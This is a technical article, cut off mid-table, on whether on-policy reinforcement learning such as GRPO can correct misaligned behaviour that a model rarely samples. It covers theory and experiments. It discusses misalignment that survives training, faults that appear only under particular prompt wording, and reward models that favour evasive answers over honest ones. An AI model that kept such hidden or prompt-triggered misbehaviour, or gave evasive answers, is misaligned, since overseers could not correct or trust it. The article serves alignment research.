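# Can On-Policy Reinforcement Learning Correct Behaviours the Policy Never Samples?

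## How reinforcement learning learns from a model's own answers

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving its actions numerical scores and making high-scoring actions more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, once a model can write fluent text. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, a scoring procedure grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights. This training is usually on-policy, which means the answers come from the current version of the model being trained.

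Because on-policy reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers, it can reward or penalise only what the model writes during training. This matters for correcting a misaligned model, meaning one whose behaviour departs from what its developers intended. If the model helps with every dangerous request, training has no refusal to reinforce. Misbehaviour that occurs only in situations the training prompts leave out goes unpenalised and may still appear in use. How strict this limit is depends on the details of the update and on how unlikely the model is to write the missing answers.

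### Policies, rollouts and rewards

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. The model therefore defines a distribution over complete answers to a prompt, and this distribution is called a *policy*. A *rollout* is one complete answer sampled from the policy during training. The *base model* is the policy before reinforcement learning starts.

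The *reward* is the score of a rollout. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the two main ways to produce it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences and then scores the rollouts. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program does the scoring, for instance by comparing a final number with the known solution. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model that the company DeepSeek trained with both kinds of scoring. Rule-based checks scored mathematics, code and logic, and reward models scored helpfulness and harmlessness, though an earlier DeepSeek model, rather than people, judged the helpfulness comparisons. A check of the final answer gives a *sparse reward*, which gives credit only for full success. A *dense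 reward* also gives credit for partial progress.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs no reward. It trains the model to imitate given answers, usually written by people or another model. This makes it *off-policy* under the classification in *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which sorts training methods by where the answers come from. Off-policy data can expose the model to behaviour it would not reliably produce by itself. On-policy training works on the situations that the model's own outputs lead to.

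Lambert notes that in practice most on-policy algorithms run slightly off-policy. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, DeepSeek sampled 8,192 rollouts at a time and spread them over 16 updates, so the last update used answers from a policy 15 updates old. This hardly affects which answers turn up at all, because the rollouts still came from a recent version of the same model.

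### From a reward to an update

Training aims to raise the expected reward. For a prompt *x*, that is the reward *r* of each possible answer *y*, weighted by the probability that the policy π gives it, where θ stands for the model's weights:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(y)$$

Nobody can score every possible answer. A standard identity from calculus, ∇π = π∇log π, gets round this by keeping the probability in the formula as a weight:

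$$\nabla J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

A sum weighted by π is an average over answers drawn from π, so a trainer can estimate it from a few rollouts. The limit comes from this sampling, because an answer with a probability of one in a million has that weight in the exact sum but almost always has zero weight in the estimate.

REINFORCE, the oldest algorithm of this kind, applies the following change to the weights for each rollout:

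$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here α is the step size, and the gradient of the log-probability is the direction to move the weights to make *y* more likely. The baseline *b* is commonly an average of recent rewards, and the *advantage*, *r* − *b*, is how much better the rollout scored than the baseline. The update makes the answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Subtracting the baseline reduces noise without changing the expected update, provided the baseline does not depend on the answer being scored. Updates of this form are called *policy gradient* updates.

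The baseline also determines whether wrong answers affect the update. With rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, a wrong answer contributes nothing to the estimated gradient. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the estimate is therefore zero unless the batch contains a correct response. With a baseline above zero, a wrong answer has a negative advantage, so the update pushes its probability down.

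Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for R1, takes its baseline from the rollouts themselves. For each prompt it samples a group of *G* answers and computes the advantage of answer *i* as

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-m}{\text{STD}}$$

Here *m* is the mean of the group's *G* rewards and STD is their standard deviation. The full objective adds clipping, which stops a single batch from moving any probability too far. It often also includes a *KL penalty*, which grows as the policy drifts from a reference policy, usually the base model. DeepSeek kept a weak KL penalty and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps.

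If one of eight rollouts is correct, and rewards are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The correct answer gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each wrong one gets about −0.38. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) derives the general formula, in which a correct answer's advantage is the square root of the ratio of wrong to correct answers. An even split would give only +1. So GRPO reinforces a correct answer most strongly when correct answers are rare. By the same arithmetic, a single wrong answer among seven correct ones gets −2.65. Some variants don't divide by the standard deviation, and Lambert warns that this weakens the learning signal from prompts where only a few rollouts succeed. Rarity alone therefore doesn't prevent GRPO from learning from a behaviour, as long as at least one example appears in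 the group.

### Groups in which every answer scores the same

If all the rewards in a group are equal, each one equals the mean, so every numerator in the formula is zero, and so is the denominator. Strictly, the advantage is then undefined, but implementations make it zero, either by convention, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains, or by adding a small constant to the denominator. Such a *uniform group* gives the update no direction.

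The advantage is zero whether the eight answers are all good or all bad. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) works through both cases and observes that the checker returns eight valid verdicts each time, but the formula produces no learning signal from them. This loss of signal is easy to miss because loss curves and accuracy figures can look stable while it happens. Scoring failures as −1 instead of 0 does not help. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses that scale and still gets zero advantage from uniform groups. It discards those groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full. Every prompt in the batch then provides a signal, but prompts on which every answer fails are left out of the update.

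A lemma in *ExTra* (2026) confirms that the reward-driven gradient vanishes when every answer in a group gets the same reward, leaving only the KL penalty, if the trainer uses one. When the reference policy is the misaligned base model, this penalty pulls the policy back towards that model, so a group of all-bad answers has no other effect on training.

Exact ties occur mainly with sparse, yes-or-no rewards. A reward model in RLHF gives scores on a continuous scale, so eight harmful answers will seldom tie, and GRPO will reinforce whichever scores highest. Because the formula divides by the spread of the group's scores, even trivial differences produce advantages of ordinary size. GRPO then updates the policy even though the group contains no aligned answer to reinforce.

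### What "never sampled" can mean

A language model's last step is a softmax, a function that turns any set of finite scores into probabilities above zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash?* that every finite answer the generation rules permit therefore has some chance of appearing. The probability is exactly zero, as a literal "never" would require, only when a rule forbids certain tokens, for instance when a sampling setting cuts off the least likely ones.

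Far more often, an answer is possible but too rare to appear in the number of rollouts that is practical to run. If good answers have a total probability *s*, the chance of at least one among *n* independent rollouts is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ. When *s* is far below 1/*n*, that chance is approximately *ns*, which is close to zero. Whether a good answer appears therefore depends on the number of rollouts as well as the model, and more sampling can produce answers that a smaller sample missed.

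How likely a behaviour is also depends on the prompt. A model may misbehave once in a million answers to ordinary questions but once in ten when a particular phrase appears. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on its own filtered answers, sampled under a system prompt that called for narrow misbehaviour. Afterwards, the model no longer showed wider misalignment under differently worded prompts, but it still gave misaligned answers about 11.7% of the time under the exact original wording. To find such behaviour efficiently, a trainer would need a prompt that triggers it, rather than more samples from prompts that don't.

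Two measures describe how rarely a policy produces good answers. *Coverage* is the probability that a policy gives to good answers. Huang and colleagues report its reciprocal, averaged over prompts, which is the expected number of samples needed to find an optimal answer. Smaller values are therefore better, and a success probability of 0.001 corresponds to a value of 1,000. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) popularised an estimator that draws *n* samples, where *n* is larger than *k*, counts the *c* correct ones, and computes the chance that *k* samples chosen at random from the *n* would include at least one correct answer. Pass@k can vary greatly with *k*. A policy with a success probability of 0.001 on a prompt has a pass@1 of 0.1% and a pass@1000 of about 63%.

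### Eight rollouts

For a group of eight, pass@8 is the chance that GRPO meets any success at all.

| Probability of a good answer | Chance that a group of 8 contains one | Groups per such event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 57% | about 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | about 13 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | about 125 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0008% | about 125,000 |

In the other groups, every rollout fails. A trainer could keep sampling the same prompt past eight rollouts until both a success and a failure had appeared. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that this would take an expected 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) − 1 rollouts for a success probability *p*. That is about 10 rollouts at one in ten, 1,000 at one in a thousand and a million at one in a million, which agrees with the table. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) concludes that with a fixed group size, difficult prompts are "statistically destined to yield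 no signal".

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question, or about 5.3 million rollouts. The run went through its set of questions only 1.6 times, so each question received about 26 rollouts on average. If a correct answer to a particular question had a fixed probability of one in a thousand, it had roughly a 2.5% chance of appearing for that question during the whole run. A behaviour that occurred once in a million answers on every question would have appeared about five times across the run.

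Correct answers were more common than this when R1-Zero began training. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. On a question with a 15.6% success rate, about 93% of groups of 16 answers contain at least one correct answer, so training had many correct answers to reinforce from the first step.

These figures are based on the assumptions that the probability stays fixed and that prompts don't affect one another. Neither assumption holds in actual training, because every update changes weights that all prompts share. Much of the dispute is about whether these shared updates can make the rare answer likely enough to be sampled.

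### The argument that on-policy training cannot correct a misaligned policy

The case for a hard limit has three premises.

1. **Updates act on what the policy samples.** An answer that appears in no rollout gets no advantage of its own, positive or negative.
2. **A misaligned policy almost never samples aligned answers** on the prompts where it is misaligned, at least within any budget a trainer can pay for.
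3. **Nothing else raises the probability of those answers.**

If all three hold, on-policy reinforcement learning leaves the misalignment unchanged. The argument also applies in reverse to hidden faults. The policy almost never samples the bad answer on the training prompts, and nothing else lowers that answer's probability, so the fault remains.

Premise 1 follows from the form of the update. Premise 2 is a claim about particular models and has to be measured, since a model that refuses one dangerous request in twenty is very different from one that refuses one in a million. The argument depends mostly on Premise 3. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) accept in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that behaviour with negligible initial probability is hard to discover and reinforce, but they say this limit applies only when rewards are sparse.

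Dense rewards are therefore one possible way around premise 3. If failed answers score higher the closer they come to the goal, the rewards in a group are no longer all equal, and training may approach the rare answer through a series of more common ones. Penalties on bad answers are another possibility. Because the probabilities of all answers must add up to one, lowering the probability of the sampled bad answers raises the probability of others, possibly including good answers that the policy has never sampled. (GRPO's group mean cancels this penalty when every answer in the group is equally bad, so the trainer would need a different baseline.) Learning could also transfer between prompts through the shared weights. For example, if the policy learns to refuse requests that it already refuses occasionally, it might start to refuse requests that it never refused before. Lastly, the trainer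 can add outside data that contains the missing answer, such as demonstrations by people or by another model.

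## What the mathematics proves about rarely sampled answers

The argument for a hard limit depends mostly on its third premise, that an answer becomes more likely only if it is sampled. For simple policies, the exact policy gradient, averaged over every possible answer, raises the logit of a rare good answer, so the premise is too strong as stated. But the increase is usually so small that training would take impractically long, and several theorems show that on some problems no algorithm can do much better without extra information.

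### The softmax gradient

Consider one prompt with a fixed list of possible answers, and a policy that stores a separate adjustable score for each. This score is the answer's *logit*, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi_i=\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}$$

Theorists call such a policy *tabular*, because it amounts to a table with one entry per answer. Raising the logit of answer *i* changes its own probability at the rate π_i(1 − π_i) and the probability of every other answer *j* at the rate −π_iπ_j. Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives the slope of the expected reward *J*:

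$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_i}=\pi_i\,(r_i-J)$$

In the formula that *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) uses in its convergence proofs, an answer's logit moves by its probability times the difference between its reward and the mean reward. If the policy gives a perfect answer once in a million times, that answer's logit therefore moves by about a millionth of the difference.

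With two answers the whole course of training is easy to work out. Let the good answer have reward 1 and probability *p*, and the bad answer reward 0, so that the mean reward is *p*. The good answer's logit rises at the rate *p*(1 − *p*) and the bad answer's logit falls at the same rate, so the gap between them widens at 2*p*(1 − *p*). The probability itself changes at *p*(1 − *p*) times the rate of the gap, which gives

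$$\frac{dp}{dt}=2p^2(1-p)^2$$

One unit of *t* corresponds to one update with a step size of 1, and smaller steps need proportionally more updates. While *p* is small, the equation is close to *dp*/*dt* = 2*p*², so 1/*p* falls by 2 per unit of time. Escape from a starting probability *p*₀ therefore takes about 1/(2*p*₀) units of time. The first doubling, for instance from one in a million to two in a million, takes half of that time.

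Supervised fine-tuning on the good answer has no such delay, because it widens the gap at a rate of 2(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is near zero.

| Starting probability | Time to reach 50% by exact policy gradient | Time to reach 50% by imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 6.6 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 506 | 4.0 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 500,013 | 7.4 |

The same equation applies to a hidden fault. If the bad answer has probability *q*, then *q* falls at a rate of 2*q*²(1 − *q*)². Even though every update points in the right direction, halving the probability of a fault that occurs once in a million answers takes another 500,000 units.

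These times assume exact gradients. In real training, the average push is the same, but it comes in rare jumps, when a rollout happens to contain the good answer. With a group of eight and a very small *p*, GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the average push about 2.65 times that of the plain gradient. This helps, but the push is still proportional to *p*. The division has its full benefit only if the group is large enough to contain the rare answer regularly. The escape time would then be about 1/√*p*₀, or 1,000 units when *p*₀ is one in a million.

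The slow escape also appears in problems with more than two answers. Huang and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Mei and others that a softmax policy trained with exact gradients can stay near a bad answer for a number of steps inversely proportional to both the best answer's starting probability and the reward gap. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that, for step sizes up to 1, gradient ascent on some problems with *K* possible answers stays on a plateau for a time proportional to *K*. This agrees with the two-answer formula, since each answer starts with probability 1/*K* when all are equally likely.

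Tasks with several dependent steps can be worse. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) analyses a chain of decisions in which, early in training, the best action at a later step has the lowest logit of the three available, and that logit keeps falling. This happens because the best action doesn't bring a higher return until the policy has learned what to do elsewhere in the chain. By then, the policy has made the action rarer than it was at the start.

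### What a penalty on a bad answer does to the others

Penalising bad answers is one possible way round the third premise, but its effect depends on where the lost probability goes. Suppose the policy samples a bad answer *b* and gives it a negative advantage of size *A*. The update lowers its logit by α*A*(1 − π_b) and raises the logit of each other answer *i* by

$$\Delta\theta_i=\alpha A\,\pi_i$$

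The increase is proportional to the probability that answer *i* already has. Common alternatives gain a lot and rare ones almost nothing.

For example, suppose bad answer X has probability 70%, bad answer Y just under 30%, and a good answer one in a million. Penalising X once, with α*A* = 1, lowers X to about 56% and raises Y to about 44%. The good answer rises to 1.08 in a million. If the policy samples and penalises Y instead, X rises to about 90% and the good answer falls to 0.64 in a million. In general, a small penalty on *b* raises the good answer's probability only if π_b plus the good answer's probability exceeds the sum of the squared probabilities of all answers. Here that sum is 0.58, so a small penalty on X makes the good answer more likely, while a small penalty on Y makes it less likely.

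When the trainer penalises every bad answer equally, the rises and falls in the good answer's probability cancel on average for small steps, except for the same slow push as before, which is proportional to that probability. Penalties can therefore move a misaligned policy from one common misbehaviour to another long before they reach an aligned answer it almost never gives. They work much better when the aligned answer is already the main alternative, as it would be for a model that either complies or refuses and does both fairly often.

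### The KL penalty allows the correction

One might suspect the KL penalty of causing the limit, since it holds the policy close to a misaligned base model. The best policy under the penalty has a simple form, which shows how much change it permits. If β is the weight of the penalty, the policy that maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence is

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

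When good answers earn a reward of 1 and bad answers earn 0, this optimum multiplies the base model's odds of a good answer by e^{1/β}. If the base model gives a good answer once in a million times, β = 0.1 multiplies those odds by about 22,000, which raises the probability of a good answer to about 2%. With β = 0.05, the multiplier is about 485 million and the probability is over 99%. Good and bad answers are equally likely when β is about 0.072.

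A moderately weak penalty thus allows an almost complete correction, even when the good answer starts with a probability of one in a million. The penalty doesn't slow the policy down at the start of training, because its gradient is zero when the policy and the base model are the same. The optimum exists, but a trainer who doesn't know which answers are good has to find them by sampling, and the formula doesn't help with that.

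### Gradients that vanish when rewards hardly vary

The tabular model ignores the neural network that computes the logits. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a bound that covers any network with a softmax output. For a prompt *x*, let *V* be the expected reward, STD the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's answers, and *L* the length of an answer in tokens. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, then

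$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\|\le 6\,L\,\gamma(x;\theta)\cdot \text{STD}^{2/3}$$

The factor γ is the maximum sensitivity of the network's logits to its weights, taken over every point in every possible answer. If nearly all of the policy's likely answers earn the same reward, whether high or low, the right-hand side is small and so is the gradient. The problem of uniform groups therefore also arises when rewards are only nearly equal.

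Razin and colleagues expect the problem when developers try to reverse a model's existing behaviour, as they do when correcting misalignment. They prove a similar bound for proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO that also limits the size of each update. Adam, the standard optimiser, rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so a prompt with a small gradient still contributes little compared with the others. The bound doesn't apply to supervised fine-tuning because its gradient depends on how unlikely the given answer is, not on how much the rewards of sampled answers vary.

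The problem also occurs in practice. In three of the seven datasets in GRUE, a text-generation benchmark, many prompts had a low average reward that came with little variation between outputs from the original GPT-2 or T5 model. Reinforcement learning raised the reward on these prompts less than on the rest. The models are small and old by current standards, so such prompts may be more or less common with newer ones.

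However, the theorem gives only a loose bound for rare answers. With a yes-or-no reward and a success probability of one in a million, the standard deviation is about 0.001, and raising it to the power 2/3 gives 0.01. The bound therefore falls by a factor of only a hundred, while the gradient in the two-answer model falls by a factor of a million. The theorem also covers only the gradient from one prompt, so it does not limit how far training on other prompts can change the answers to this one.

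### The base model barrier

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) determines, for a simplified language model, how many graded answers a trainer needs to find a correct answer that the base model practically never gives. The model's answers are *N* tokens long, with *k* choices for each token. A fixed set of features describes each prompt and partial answer, and training adjusts only the weights on those features, like training only the last layer of a network. Every prompt has exactly one correct answer. Some setting of the weights scores each correct next token above every other token by at least a margin γ, provided the preceding tokens are correct.

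The reward is 1 if the whole answer is correct and 0 otherwise. On prompts where the base model gives the correct answer with probability α, a variant of policy gradient can raise that probability to 1 − ε with about (1/α + 1/ε)/γ² *reward queries* (requests to grade an answer). This and the later counts leave out logarithmic factors. If α is one in a hundred, this takes few queries. But for a base model no better than random guessing, α is *k*^(−*N*), so the number of queries grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

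Most base models do well on some prompts and almost always fail on others, so Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define a *likelihood quantile*. For an error rate ε, it is the probability of a correct answer that the base model exceeds on all but a fraction ε of prompts. Suppose a base model has at least a 1% chance of answering correctly on 95% of prompts and almost no chance on the remaining 5%. A little training can then bring the error rate down to slightly above 5%. Reducing it further requires solving the remaining prompts, and the amount of training required jumps to the exponential range, a jump called the *base model barrier*.

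A better algorithm cannot remove the barrier in general. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu show that, for certain base models and features, every learner has some set of prompts on which it needs about as many queries as their method. This holds however the learner chooses its answers, so off-policy sampling doesn't help unless it brings in information about the correct answers. In the worst case, more pretraining helps only by solving the task itself. The model then needs about 1/(γ²ε) worked examples before its likelihood quantile at ε rises above that of random guessing, and with somewhat more examples, ordinary supervised training already reaches an error of ε.

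Rewards for each step remove the exponential growth in the number of queries. If a checker can confirm after every token that the answer is still correct, the learner can try tokens at each position until one passes, then move to the next. With *k* choices per token and *N* tokens, this takes on the order of *Nk* queries in the worst case, instead of *k*^*N*. For 32 choices and 128 tokens, *Nk* is 4,096, whereas *k*^*N* has 193 digits. Step-by-step checks also work with a much weaker base model. If the model gives each correct next token a probability of one half, it completes a 20-token answer correctly about once in a million tries, but with these checks it needs only about 40 token attempts. In a small synthetic test, on-policy training with rewards for each token improved performance on prompts whose correct answer had a starting probability below 10⁻¹², while rewards for the final answer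 had no effect.

The theorem assumes that the checker is always right and can recognise correct partial answers as well as correct complete ones. This is reasonable for some mathematical derivations but harder to justify for honesty, where the first half of a truthful answer may look just like the first half of a deceptive one. However, the assumption of a single correct answer overstates the barrier for many safety problems. A refusal is short and has many acceptable wordings, so its total probability is likely far higher than *k*^(−*N*).

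### Losing a good answer during training

A good answer can also start out common and become rare. Huang and colleagues prove that policy gradient can destroy good coverage while the reward rises, and they call this *coverage collapse*. Their example has one prompt and a tabular policy. The best answer has reward 1 and a starting probability of 1/6. A runner-up has reward 1 − 3ε, for a small ε, and a starting probability of 1/3. Many answers with reward 0 share the remaining half of the probability.

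At first both good answers have rewards well above the mean, so both logits rise. But each logit's update is proportional to its answer's probability, so the runner-up's logit rises about twice as fast. As the runner-up takes probability from the worthless answers, the mean reward approaches the runner-up's reward, and the best answer's advantage shrinks to almost nothing. By then the best answer is also rare, so its update, the product of its probability and its advantage, is tiny.

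The best answer's probability must fall to roughly e^(−1/(4√ε)) before the policy can come within ε of the maximum reward and stay there. The number of updates needed to get there grows at least in proportion to the reciprocal of that probability. For ε = 0.0001, the best answer's probability drops from one in six to less than one in ten billion. This happens even with exact gradients, so more rollouts per update would not prevent it. Sampling the untrained base model, by contrast, would find the best answer in six tries on average.

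A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent the collapse either. The penalty must be weak for the policy to get within ε of the maximum, and a weak penalty noticeably counters the collapse only after the best answer has become exponentially rare.

The extreme numbers depend on a runner-up that is almost as good as the best answer. At ε = 0.0001, the runner-up earns 0.9997, and few developers would care about the difference. Huang and colleagues also tested a milder version, with rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0 and a starting probability of 1/16 for the best answer. Policy gradient with a fixed reference needed 7,364 updates to reach a mean reward of 0.99. This version is closer to a realistic alignment concern. If a reward model gives 0.8 to a pleasant evasion and 1 to an honest answer, and the evasion is more common at the start, training may make honest answers rarer for a long time while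 the reward curve shows no obvious problem.

The remedy they analyse is to replace the reference policy regularly with the latest policy, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. The KL penalty can then be strong, which keeps each round of training close to its starting point. If every round reached its optimum exactly, the policy after *t* rounds would be

$$\pi_t(y)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{t\eta r(y)}$$

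where 1/η is the weight of the penalty. Every round multiplies the odds of a good answer against a worthless one by the same factor, e^η, however rare the good answer is. With η = 1, twenty rounds lead to the same policy as the single penalty of 0.05 in the earlier example. In the milder test, resetting the reference every 100 updates cut the time to a reward of 0.99 from 7,364 updates to 2,911, and resetting it every 10 updates cut it to 520.

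Huang and colleagues prove that if each round comes close enough to its optimum, then on most prompts the policy keeps giving optimal answers at least half as often as the base model did. Resets thus preserve the base model's coverage of optimal answers but don't add coverage it lacks. For versions of PPO and GRPO with resets, the number of samples the guarantee requires grows in proportion to the number of tries the base model needs to find an optimal answer, so it is still very large for a one-in-a-million answer. These full guarantees also assume that the features are frozen and that the reward is a linear function of them.

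### Deliberate exploration

The methods so far rely on the policy happening to sample a good answer. Reinforcement learning theory also has methods that deliberately explore unfamiliar answers, and *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) adapts one of them to RLHF. It starts from direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy directly to people's choices between pairs of answers, without training a separate reward model. In online DPO, the current policy generates both answers in each pair.

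The first result is a proof that online DPO can fail with only two possible answers. For any small penalty weight β, there is a base model from which every policy in the first ½e^{1/(8β)} rounds (about 134,000 at β = 0.01) can stay at least 1/8 below the best achievable score, which is reward minus the KL penalty. The probability of this failure doesn't shrink as β does. The base model in the proof gives the better answer so little probability that training may never compare it with the worse one.

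Their method, XPO, changes one line of the algorithm. In each round, one answer of the pair comes from the current policy and the other from the base model. An extra term in the training objective lowers the probability of the base model's answers. Among policies that fit the collected preferences about equally well, training therefore favours those that move away from the base model's usual answers. Xie and colleagues prove that XPO finds a near-optimal policy with a moderate number of preference labels, whether or not the base model has good coverage. The proof relies on standard assumptions, including that the model can represent the optimal policy.

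The bonus seems to address the third premise directly, since it can raise the probability of answers that no rollout has contained. It works because answers share features. If each answer is described by *d* numbers, each label gives information about all answers with similar features, and the number of labels needed grows with *d*² rather than with the number of answers. In a tabular policy, every answer has its own feature, so *d* equals the number of answers and the benefit disappears.

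A method that needs few labels may still need a lot of computation. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) counts the two separately. In its framework, an algorithm can obtain answers only by sampling them from a model, either the base model or one with any setting of the trainable weights. The paper measures coverage as the largest factor by which the optimal policy raises any answer's probability above its probability under the base model. In the earlier example with β = 0.05, this factor is about 998,000.

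They prove that an algorithm must either grade at least an eighth of all possible answers or generate a number of samples that grows with this factor, up to a ceiling set by β and *d*. In the proof, one good answer is hidden among many. An algorithm can sample from the base model until that answer appears, or it can search for weights that make the answer likely. Searching for weights takes exponentially long in *d*, because only weights very close to the right ones raise the answer's probability noticeably.

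Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that comes close to this limit. It draws many answers from the base model but asks for rewards only when a pair differs enough from those already graded. This keeps the number of labels small, but the number of samples still grows with the coverage factor. They prove that no label-efficient method can run in reasonable (polynomial) time if it explores only with ordinary softmax policies, as XPO does. SpannerSampling is feasible because it does extra computation when generating answers, such as drawing many candidates and keeping a selected few. Exploring token by token can reduce the computation further, because it depends on the probability of each next token rather than that of the whole answer. This result requires that a token-by-token model of the same kind can represent the optimal policy.

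### Worst cases and transfer between prompts

Most of these lower bounds show only that some hard problem exists. Foster and colleagues put the good answer where the features give no useful information about it, and Huang and colleagues choose a runner-up that almost matches the best answer. A developer correcting a real model may face a much easier problem. The positive results are also limited, because they assume fixed features and rewards that are linear in them. A language model's internal features change during training, and its rewards need not be linear in those features.

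The largest omission is transfer between prompts. Tabular models have none, because each answer has its own logit. Linear models allow some through their shared weights, but the lower bounds use prompts on which this sharing doesn't help. A small calculation shows how much transfer could matter. Suppose a policy can either refuse or comply, and refusing earns a reward of 1 on two dangerous prompts, A and B. The policy refuses half the time on A and once in a million times on B. A single shared weight raises the logit of refusing equally on both prompts.

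With the exact gradient, training on prompt B alone takes about a million units of time to raise its refusal rate to 50%, compared with about 1,600 when training on both prompts together. At first, prompt A drives most of the increase in B's refusal rate, until B's own gradient is no longer negligible. After that, B's own refusals drive most of the increase. This effect considerably weakens the third premise, and no theorem about a single prompt can capture it.

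The example assumes perfect sharing. If refusals on the two prompts depended on entirely separate weights, training on A would not affect refusals on B. Sharing can also be harmful. For instance, rewarding compliance with harmless requests can make the policy comply with dangerous ones. Real networks fall somewhere between perfect sharing and none, and the degree of sharing has to be measured by experiment.

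## Experiments that set the starting probability by hand

The most direct way to measure the limit is to vary how often a model gives a particular answer and then run reinforcement learning on each version. Clay and colleagues did this with two targets, a film quotation and the answer to one competition problem. They trained with both sparse and dense rewards, so their experiments also test whether a dense reward can reinforce an answer the policy hardly ever samples.

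### A quotation with a sparse reward

The first target was the "box of chocolates" line from *Forrest Gump*, in lower case and without punctuation. Clay and colleagues used four of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used each model unmodified and in two fine-tuned versions. To raise the quotation's probability, they fine-tuned the model on film quotations, a fifth of which were the target. To suppress it, they reversed the fine-tuning objective, so each update made the target less likely. None of the suppressed models produced it in 10,000 samples.

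The sparse reward was 1 for an answer that contained the quotation, minus up to half for extra text, and 0 for any other answer.

| Model | Unmodified, before training | Unmodified, after | Raised, before training | Raised, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |

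All four suppressed models stayed at 0.00%.

The unmodified models differ in size and training as well as in starting probability, so comparing them with one another gives weak evidence. Comparing each model with its own fine-tuned version gives stronger evidence. Qwen3-8B, the largest of the four, learned nothing in its original state but learned the quotation perfectly once fine-tuning had made it common.

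Qwen3-1.7B improved about twentyfold, from 0.48% to 10.0%, although Clay and colleagues write that it failed entirely. Qwen2-1.5B also improved, from about 31 successes in 10,000 samples to 71, which is more than chance would explain. Both models may just have been learning slowly. Qwen2-7B's reward stayed on a plateau for about 40 steps before it rose sharply. If plateau length is inversely proportional to the starting probability, as in the two-answer formula, the plateau would last about 290 steps for Qwen3-1.7B and about 450 for Qwen2-1.5B.

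A model that produces no quotation in 10,000 samples could still have a success rate of up to about 0.03%, or one in 3,300. No model in the experiment had a measured starting probability between 0.03% and 0.31%, so the results don't show where learning becomes impractical.

### Partial credit for a similar sentence

For the dense version, Clay and colleagues used edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. If *D* is the distance between the answer and the target, and *n* is the length of the longer of the two, the reward is

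$$r=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{D}{n}\right)$$

The target has 68 characters. An answer that omits the last word, "get", is four edits away and earns 0.94, compared with 0 under the sparse reward.

With this reward, Qwen3-1.7B went from 0.48% to 48.8%, and Qwen2-1.5B went from 0.31% to 7.0%. Qwen3-8B stayed at zero, as did the suppressed models. Edit distance compares spelling, so an unrelated sentence that shares letters with the target can score higher than a close paraphrase. This may be why the reward didn't help Qwen3-8B produce the quotation, although the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

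When fine-tuning had already made the quotation common, however, Qwen3-1.7B produced the exact wording less often after training with the dense reward than with the sparse one. Clay and colleagues suggest that edit distance gives too little extra reward for an exact match. The figures are consistent with this, since supplying the missing "get" raises the reward only from 0.94 to 1.

### Partial credit for steps towards an answer

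The second target was the answer to a 2025 AIME problem, which is to find how many pairs of integers *x* and *y* between −100 and 100 satisfy 12*x*² − *xy* − 6*y*² = 0. The left side factors into (4*x* − 3*y*)(3*x* + 2*y*), which gives one set of 51 solutions and another of 67. Both sets include *x* = *y* = 0, so the answer is 117. Counting that pair twice gives 118.

Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on this one problem. For the dense reward, a second language model with 32 billion weights read each solution and looked for five steps:

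| Step | Credit |
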